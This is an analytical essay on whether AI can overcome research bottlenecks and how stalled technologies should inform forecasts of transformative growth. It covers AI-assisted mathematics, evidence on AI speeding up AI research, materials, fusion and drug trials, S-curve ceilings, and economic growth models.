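The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that machines had helped to improve machines for decades without causing runaway growth. At Intel, for example, faster chips gave engineers faster computers, which ran better simulations and automated more of the design of the next chips. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's.

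Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* builds on this argument. Computer programs already do calculations that no person could, and engineers in almost every field depend on them. Vinding doubts that human programmers are the main obstacle to better machines. He argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon be limited by hardware and energy, which depend on the rest of the economy.

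The usual reply is that people still limited Intel's progress, because engineers had to decide what to simulate and what to do with the results even as the company's computers became enormously faster. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes, expected rapid self-improvement only after an AI became better than people at designing AI. No computer could do that in 2010, so the absence of runaway growth is poor evidence about what would happen if one could.

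Bloom and his co-authors' figures partly support this reply. Intel increased its research effort several hundredfold after 1971, which it would probably not have done if faster computers could have replaced engineers. But the figures don't show what would have limited Intel next if engineers had been free and unlimited. Naam and Vinding may be right that factories would have been the next limit.

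### The slowest necessary step

Their argument is an example of a general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project spends a share w of its time on steps that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share of time AI can't speed up | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
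|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | no limit |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If a project takes three months of thought and nine months of testing, an AI that thinks instantly saves only the three months.

The rule assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments in the same order. AI could change that by running more tests at once. A laboratory that charges a battery twice a day needs 500 days to find out whether the battery survives 1,000 charges, but it can test a thousand designs over the same 500 days. AI could also choose better experiments, so that fewer fail, or replace some of them with simulations. How much AI can help therefore varies by field, and mathematics is the extreme case because it needs no physical experiments.

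### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. An AI system can therefore try many approaches and discard the failures without waiting for laboratory experiments. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

One result removed a supposed barrier, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of simple logical conditions. With n unknowns, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The best proven methods had cut the time to about 1.31ⁿ, but under the hypothesis the time must always grow like cⁿ, for some fixed c greater than 1. Many other results about which problems are hard relied on this hypothesis.

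In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), reports that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes the hypothesis separately and says that an internal model found the central algorithm with no human input. For every c above 1, these algorithms take less than cⁿ time once n is large enough, but they may still be too slow to use in practice.

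The hypothesis was a conjecture based largely on experts' failure to find a faster method. The Carnot limit on engines, by contrast, follows from a law of nature, and no amount of research could refute it in the same way.

AI has also confirmed that some limits are real. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

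These proofs are strong evidence that AI can overcome difficulty when the main constraint is a shortage of ideas and results are easy to check. Progress has been less dramatic on some other problems. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that raised the record "rank" of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique from 2006, so the gain came mostly from searching harder.

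### AI research itself

AI research is a useful intermediate case between mathematics and laboratory science. It requires experiments, but researchers run them on computers, and a company can run more by buying more chips.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI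 accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

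In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much extra research labour would be needed to double the rate of progress. She starts from effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If computing power and algorithms each supply half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms supply a larger share, the increase can be smaller. She allows for a factor of two to three.

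Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power does not change, discovering algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

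On these assumptions, ten times the labour has only doubled the rate of progress, as the bottleneck argument would predict. That is still a large gain for one year. However, the tenfold figure comes from a model, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted that analysis too, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

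The acceleration may instead have come from a new training method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This was about when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the earlier speed-up came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. AI could not have done much to speed up OpenAI's research in 2024, so perhaps Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

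METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason it has lasted. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because a new training method should raise the rate of progress once, whereas AI assistance should raise it again as the assistants improve.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It said AI had automated some parts of the work but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. If so, writing code was not the slowest step in the company's research.

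In late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Either the position changed within weeks or he used a looser standard than the report. The report is better evidence because it tried to measure the effect.

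OpenAI has published a different kind of measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, although standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

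This does not mean that research has become seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well, much of the sudden drop would be delayed progress by human researchers. gw does not claim that this explanation is certain, but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one.

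Loss also captures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In 2026, OpenAI's loss seems to have broken its trend while two capability indexes stayed on theirs. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

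AI has probably sped up AI research at Anthropic, but public evidence can't establish by how much, and there is less reason to think the whole industry has sped up. Even a large gain in AI research would be a poor guide to gains in battery or drug research, because AI researchers can get experimental results within hours or weeks.

### Materials and battery electrolytes

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to predict whether a crystal would be stable, which can help chemists decide which materials to make. They checked the most promising candidates with slower quantum-mechanical calculations and added the results to the training data. After several rounds, more than 80 percent of the candidates passed the check. They listed about 380,000 new crystals as stable, compared with about 48,000 known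 before. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

Stability alone does not make a compound useful. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many contained scarce radioactive elements, and others were small variations on known materials. The network had made candidates easy to generate, but chemists already had more than they could test.

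Making materials automatically has proved harder than predicting them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory in California had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the laboratory's X-ray data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. The software had misread some of the data. It had also treated the atoms in each compound as regularly ordered, when many of the products were probably known materials in which atoms of different elements share the same positions. The laboratory could mix and heat powders quickly but lacked a reliable way to identify the products.

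A search for battery electrolytes gives an idea of how long each step takes. In 2024 Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described using AI and conventional simulations to narrow 32 million candidates to 18 in about 80 hours. They then made a solid electrolyte in which sodium replaces up to 70 percent of the lithium. Microsoft said the whole project, up to a working prototype battery, took less than nine months.

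Eighty hours is little more than 1 percent of nine months, so a faster computer would now save almost no time. The screening may have saved years of testing poor candidates. But a prototype does not establish whether an electrolyte can resist dendrites for years or be made without flaws in large cells, so manufacturers have to build those cells to find out.

### Plasma control

Fusion researchers have used AI to control plasmas, which can change shape or become unstable within milliseconds. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a program in a simulator and used it to control a small Swiss tokamak. The program adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held plasma in several shapes, including as two separate plasmas at once. Engineers normally design a set of controllers by hand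 for each new shape.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) worked on preventing an instability that tears the magnetic field inside a plasma and can end an experiment. They trained a program on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict the instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. In tests on the machine, a second program avoided the instability by adjusting the heating and the plasma's shape.

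Such programs should let researchers get more out of each tokamak and damage it less often. However, the programs learn from simulators or past experiments, and no tokamak has yet produced data on a plasma that mostly heats itself. AI also can't shorten the years of testing that a reactor wall needs. Better control could help SPARC reach its projected gain sooner, but people still have to build and run the machine.

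### Drug trials

Drug research is a harder test for AI because the slowest step is running trials in people. A company has to check that a drug is safe, usually in a few dozen volunteers (Phase I), then look for signs that it works in patients (Phase II), and then confirm this in a larger trial (Phase III). A drug meant to improve five-year survival takes at least five years to test, unless doctors can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

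In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues counted how many drugs from AI-focused companies had passed each phase. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, or 88 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent for drugs in general. In Phase II, only 4 of 10 did, about the usual rate. AI seems to help chemists design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but there is no sign yet that it helps them predict which molecules will treat a disease. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, since 4 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

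If these rates held, 35 percent of AI-discovered drugs would get through both phases, compared with 20 percent of drugs that have a 50 percent chance of passing Phase I and a 40 percent chance of passing Phase II. Companies would need a little over half as many AI-discovered candidates for each one that reached Phase III.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug rentosertib and the protein it acts on. The company took about 18 months to get from the protein to a candidate ready for safety studies, but results from patients appeared more than four years later. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave the drug or a placebo to 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but each dose group had only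 about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

Longer trials can reverse early results. Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, reported encouraging brain scans from a Phase II trial of REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm the improvement.

About nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If AI could pick only the successful ones, companies would need about a tenth as many candidates to produce the same number of drugs, but they would still have to test each one. This would be a large improvement, but it would recover only part of the hundredfold loss of productivity in drug research between 1950 and 2010.

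## What stalled technologies imply for forecasts of transformative technology

A transformative technology changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters who ask whether AI will do so use the record of delayed technologies in two ways. Some use it as a base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. Most promised breakthroughs came late, so they expect the next one to come late too, but the base rate depends on which past cases count as similar. Others add a ceiling to a growth model, so that progress slows as technology nears a physical limit. This ceiling is hard to estimate before progress has started to slow.

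### Choosing a comparison class

A base rate's comparison class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. The table gives the record for five comparison classes. The cost figures come from Farmer and Lafond, and the history of oil forecasts comes from *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021).

| Comparison class | Record |
|---|---|
| Innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000 | Fewer than half arrived on time |
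| Computing and communications items on the same list | About 80 percent arrived on time |
| Technologies with cost records | 53 of 66 clearly became cheaper |
| Leading solid-state battery programmes | None of five had a large factory by 2026 |
| Forecasts that world oil production would soon peak | Production kept rising |

AI is software that runs on chips, so a forecast of more capable AI seems to belong with forecasts about computing. Transforming the economy would also take robots, power plants and laboratories, and forecasts about physical equipment have a worse record than those about computing. Suppose a predicted transformation depends on better software, better robots and more power plants, and their chances of arriving by the predicted date are 80, 40 and 40 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that all arrive on time is about 13 percent. The chance is higher if success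 in one makes the others more likely, as it would if AI helped to design the robots.

Forecasts that a limit will soon stop growth can also be wrong, as those for oil show. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and other forecasters have been announcing an imminent peak ever since. Anyone who discounts promised breakthroughs because of their poor record should discount forecasts of limits for the same reason.

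Forecasts of economic growth depend on the choice of period in the same way. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. A large acceleration would therefore be unprecedented in the shorter record but not in the longer one. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, uses the longer record, which contains only a few such transitions, to predict that within about 70 years the world economy will be doubling every one to two weeks.

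Long trends can also mislead. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about AI's future are often disagreements about the history of technology. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who concluded in 1909 from the doubling rate of coal extraction that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also extend a technology's own past trend. Farmer and Lafond tested this method on historical data. For each of many past dates, they took the average change in cost over the previous five years, projected it up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

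In their model, random shocks to costs accumulate. The expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, is then roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of years of data behind the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that grows every year. With five years of data, the sum is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about three times as large.

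The actual errors grew at about this rate, though they were larger than independent shocks would have produced. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias, but over longer periods technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast. Some technologies did slow down, but not often or sharply enough to make trends useless. Forecasts also got better when Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 years of data instead of five, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable.

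Their forecast for solar modules started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending the annual decline of 10 percent gives about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95 percent range from about $0.02 to more than $1. The same trend gives $0.45 for 2019, when Roser's figure is $0.38.

Forecasts based on cumulative production are only slightly better than those based on time, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two usually miss in the same direction.

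The method is less useful for the technologies people complain about most. Fusion electricity has never been sold, so it has no price trend to extend. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which to drop. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

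AI, by contrast, is hard to forecast because it is improving so fast. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, faster-improving technologies were less predictable. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57 percent a year. Epoch AI's estimate for AI is a 13-fold drop each year, or 92 percent, which is far outside the sample's range.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Extending a straight trend ignores limits, so some forecasters fit an S-curve to the data and use it to estimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues explain that this rarely works before the curve bends, because early data contain a lot of information about how fast a technology grows without constraints but very little about what will eventually stop it.

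Two hypothetical technologies start at a performance of 1 and initially double every two years. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. Each grows at a constant rate k until its performance, x, reaches half its ceiling, L. After that, its growth rate is 2k(1 − x/L).

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 |
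| 12 | 62 | 64 |
| 16 | 96 | 256 |
| 20 | 99.8 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 100 | 9,772 |

In year 10, a forecaster with perfect data could not tell the two technologies apart, although one will end up 100 times better than the other. In year 12 they differ by 3 percent, which measurement error could easily hide. By year 16 the difference is obvious, but the first technology has already reached 96 percent of its ceiling.

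On an ordinary logistic curve, growth slows slightly from the start, so perfect data would reveal the ceiling, but real data are too noisy. A technology at 5 percent of its ceiling grows only 5 percent more slowly than at first, for example at 33 percent a year instead of 35, and most technologies' growth rates vary more than that from year to year.

S-curves fitted to data from before the bend tend to underestimate the ceiling. They usually put the bend close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth began to slow very early. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, similarly advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. It adds that some researchers don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

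Forecasters do not have to guess a limit from past performance if they know it independently. Engineers, for example, knew the Betz limit for wind turbines long before turbines came close to it. But knowing the limit of one design does little to predict how its successors will perform. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technologies follow one S-curve after another, each steeper than the last, and that the whole sequence grows exponentially. Computing fits this pattern well, but passenger aircraft have not become faster since Concorde, which shows that a new S-curve does not always follow.

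### Roodman's model and its critics

David Roodman, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, extrapolated growth from many thousands of years of world economic history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, a larger economy can support more people and more invention, which makes it grow faster.

Mathematically, this kind of feedback can make output infinite on a definite date. Suppose the economy takes 20 years to double and each later doubling takes 30 percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 20 years, 14 years, 9.8 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 20/0.3, or about 67 years.

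Roodman's model adds random shocks, which make the date of an explosion uncertain. In the latest version, Roodman (2026) reports that most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, and that an explosion is "all but inevitable", with a median date of 2047. Infinite output is impossible. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman points out that including natural resources in the model removes the infinities, but that an explosion can then end in collapse. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

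Vinding objects that the model fits recent history badly. Growth rates between 1600 and 1970 were nearly all higher than its typical prediction, while those from 1980 to 2019 were all lower, and the gap generally widened with time. By his figures, the world economy had doubled three times since 1965, yet its growth rate had fallen from about 6 percent to about 3. Before then, growth had almost always sped up over three consecutive doublings. Vinding thinks growth may already have peaked, though he doesn't claim this is the most likely explanation.

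*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers a reply for those who expect explosive growth. It argues that if ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. For most of history, extra output led to more people, who produced more ideas. In modern times, richer families have had fewer children, which broke the link. AI could restore it, because a company with more money can run more copies of a program.

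Diminishing returns determine whether the restored feedback would be strong enough to accelerate growth. Suppose that 1 percent more machines and AI workers raise output by α percent. In Bloom and his co-authors' model, 1 percent more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by 1/β percent. If machines, AI workers and research all grow in step with the economy, growth accelerates when α + 1/β is greater than 1 and fades when it is less. With β at 3.4, α has to exceed about 0.71 for growth to accelerate.

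In a 2023 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu arrived at a similar threshold of 0.68 and thought explosive growth would be hard to avoid if AI could replace human labour. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies that this conclusion depends on small differences in numbers that nobody has measured under such conditions. Demand could also hold growth back. A pizzeria that keeps getting more productive eventually makes more pizza than people want, so they spend their money on something harder to produce. According to the essay, AI will probably bring a series of S-curves that speed up growth for a while, but the economy is unlikely to keep growing by 30 percent a year, which would double it every 2.6 years.

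The poor fit since 1980 is a good reason to distrust Roodman's dates, because the feedback they depend on has been weak for decades. The poor fit is much weaker evidence about an economy in which AI can do most jobs. The important disagreement is over how much of that economy would still depend on things that cannot grow quickly, such as land, energy and work that only people can do.

### How Vinding's forecasts have fared

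Vinding's main forecast, that growth will not explode, has held so far. Productivity in American private business has grown by about 1 percent a year since 2019. But this is not much of a test, since even Roodman's model puts the median date of an explosion in the 2040s.

One of Vinding's supporting claims was wrong. He wrote that the exponential growth from 2012 to 2018 in the computing power behind the largest AI training runs "does not appear to have continued after 2018". Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

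He had thought the earlier growth too expensive to last, noting that the AI company DeepMind lost more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. But investors were willing to pay far more. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the growth since 2018 mainly to the use of more chips, and partly to longer training runs and better hardware.

Vinding was right that hardware was improving more slowly, but he mistakenly treated this as a limit on total computing power, which companies could still increase by buying more machines.

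Developers cannot keep buying more computing power at this rate forever. According to Epoch AI, training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. The leading developers will probably reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped lengthening, the annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. The largest runs would therefore need a rising share of the world's chips, unless developers trained on fewer chips or chipmakers expanded faster.

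### How far AI could improve

Growth in computing power would matter less if AI were already close to its limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how far away those limits are in effective compute.

| Source of improvement | Headroom, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
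| Chip technology, present type of chip | about 2 |
| Chip technology, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

For the software estimate, they assume that the human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while a person learns over a lifetime. They expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to need 10²⁹, assuming that computing power would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation is as useful in a computer as in a brain, software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude just by learning as efficiently as a person. They add another 4 to 12 because a person spends little time studying, and because evolution probably did not find the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

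Every step is uncertain. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1/200 of the figure for GPT-6. Starting from Grok 4 instead would reduce the midpoint to about 11 orders of magnitude. A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so a program that starts from nothing may need more training than a person does. Most of the 13 orders of magnitude come from improving on the brain, and the high guess for that step is 100 million times the low one.

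The lower figure for chips is the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues calculated for ordinary designs. Davidson and colleagues get the higher figure by assuming that a calculation on 8-bit numbers has to erase only about ten bits, little more than the difference in bits between the inputs and the output. Ordinary circuits use far more steps than this implies. If each 8-bit calculation erased 1,000 bits, the unrounded estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude would fall to 4.5. The extra energy needed for reliable switching would lower it by another one or two orders of magnitude, to about 3.

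The estimate for production depends on energy. AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They suppose that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude.

The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so 3,000 times as much is about 10,000 terawatts. To generate that much, solar panels with today's record efficiency for silicon would have to catch more than a fifth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This is physically possible, but people would have to give up most of the land or cover large parts of the ocean. The last orders of magnitude that physics allows are therefore of little use for predicting what people will build.

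Even much lower estimates leave AI far more room to improve than motors or solar panels have. With 5 orders of magnitude of improvement left in software, 2 in chips and 2 in production, effective compute could still grow a billionfold. Nobody knows how much more useful that would make AI, or how long it would take.

### Ceilings in an economic model

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy by Epoch AI, combines limits with rising difficulty. Its equations for chips and software start from the same idea as Bloom and his co-authors' model. Epoch AI then multiplies growth by

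(log M − log A) / (log M − log A₀)

where A is the present level of the technology, A₀ the level at the start and M the maximum. The factor falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling.

Suppose chips can become 200 times more efficient, and the growth rate of their efficiency falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude already gained. After a 14-fold improvement, they are halfway to the ceiling in orders of magnitude, so the growth rate has halved. On a logistic curve, it would have fallen by only 7 percent at the same point. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the ceiling but disagree about the next decade, and they will not be able to tell from early data which curve is right.

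The model also limits how quickly the supply of chips can grow. The cost of adding computing power rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, because a new chip factory takes roughly two years to build and its suppliers cannot expand quickly. About 30 percent of the existing stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

GATE also has a limit for heat, which caps the world's usable computing power at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. That is the most that the best possible ordinary chips could perform with 1 percent of the solar energy reaching the Earth, and it equals the output of nearly seven million billion Nvidia H100 chips. The cap therefore has almost no effect on forecasts for the next few years, and construction times and costs matter much sooner.

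The GATE model leaves out progress outside AI and assumes a fixed set of tasks that AI gradually automates. Users also have to choose how much effective compute would automate all of them, which nobody knows. GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting a date.

### How fast factories could build factories

Some forecasters expect AI to cause an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. At first, AI would direct human workers, and better management might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots would replace the workers, and production could grow without waiting for people to be born and trained.

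Today's factories give a first estimate of the speed. American manufacturers add about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they put all of that value into new buildings and equipment, they could replace their entire stock in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year.

Reinvesting all output would leave nothing for consumers. If manufacturers reinvested a third of its value and 5 percent of their equipment wore out each year, the stock of equipment would grow by about 11 percent a year and double in six to seven years. Factories also need mines, power stations and roads, which require more capital. But robots that earned high profits would attract investment from the rest of the economy.

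Growth could accelerate as robots became cheaper. With a learning rate of 20 percent, about the same as for batteries and solar panels, the cost of a robot would halve after roughly three doublings of production, so the same investment would buy twice as many robots. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, a billionfold expansion would take less than six years, or almost 30 if the first doubling took five years.

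Biology suggests how short doubling times could become. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. But flies build themselves from food already rich in energy and useful molecules, while a chip factory needs extremely pure materials and machines from hundreds of suppliers. Solid-state batteries and fusion reactors show that a working prototype can be many years away from reliable production. AI might shorten that delay, but a forecast of doubling times in weeks assumes that it has already solved most of the problems that delayed other hardware.

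### Where progress ends and how fast it gets there

Over the next decade, the speed of AI progress, which depends on how difficult further improvements are, matters much more than the physical limit at which progress would end.

According to studies that *GATE* cites, better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. If software efficiency keeps doubling every year, it will be about 1,000 times higher after ten years, a gain of 3 orders of magnitude. This forecast changes little whether the total room for improvement is 5 or 13 orders of magnitude, unless growth slows long before the limit, as it does in GATE.

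Software efficiency would improve about 10,000-fold in ten years if it doubled every 9 months, but only about 180-fold if it doubled every 16 months. Progress could be slower than either rate if research gets harder, or faster if AI speeds up research.

Physical limits matter more in forecasts for a motor that is already 90 percent efficient than in forecasts for fusion or AI. AI is more like fusion than like the motor. Physics allows a fusion power plant, but forecasters can't infer from this whether engineers will need 15 years or 50 to build one that works reliably at a price people will pay.
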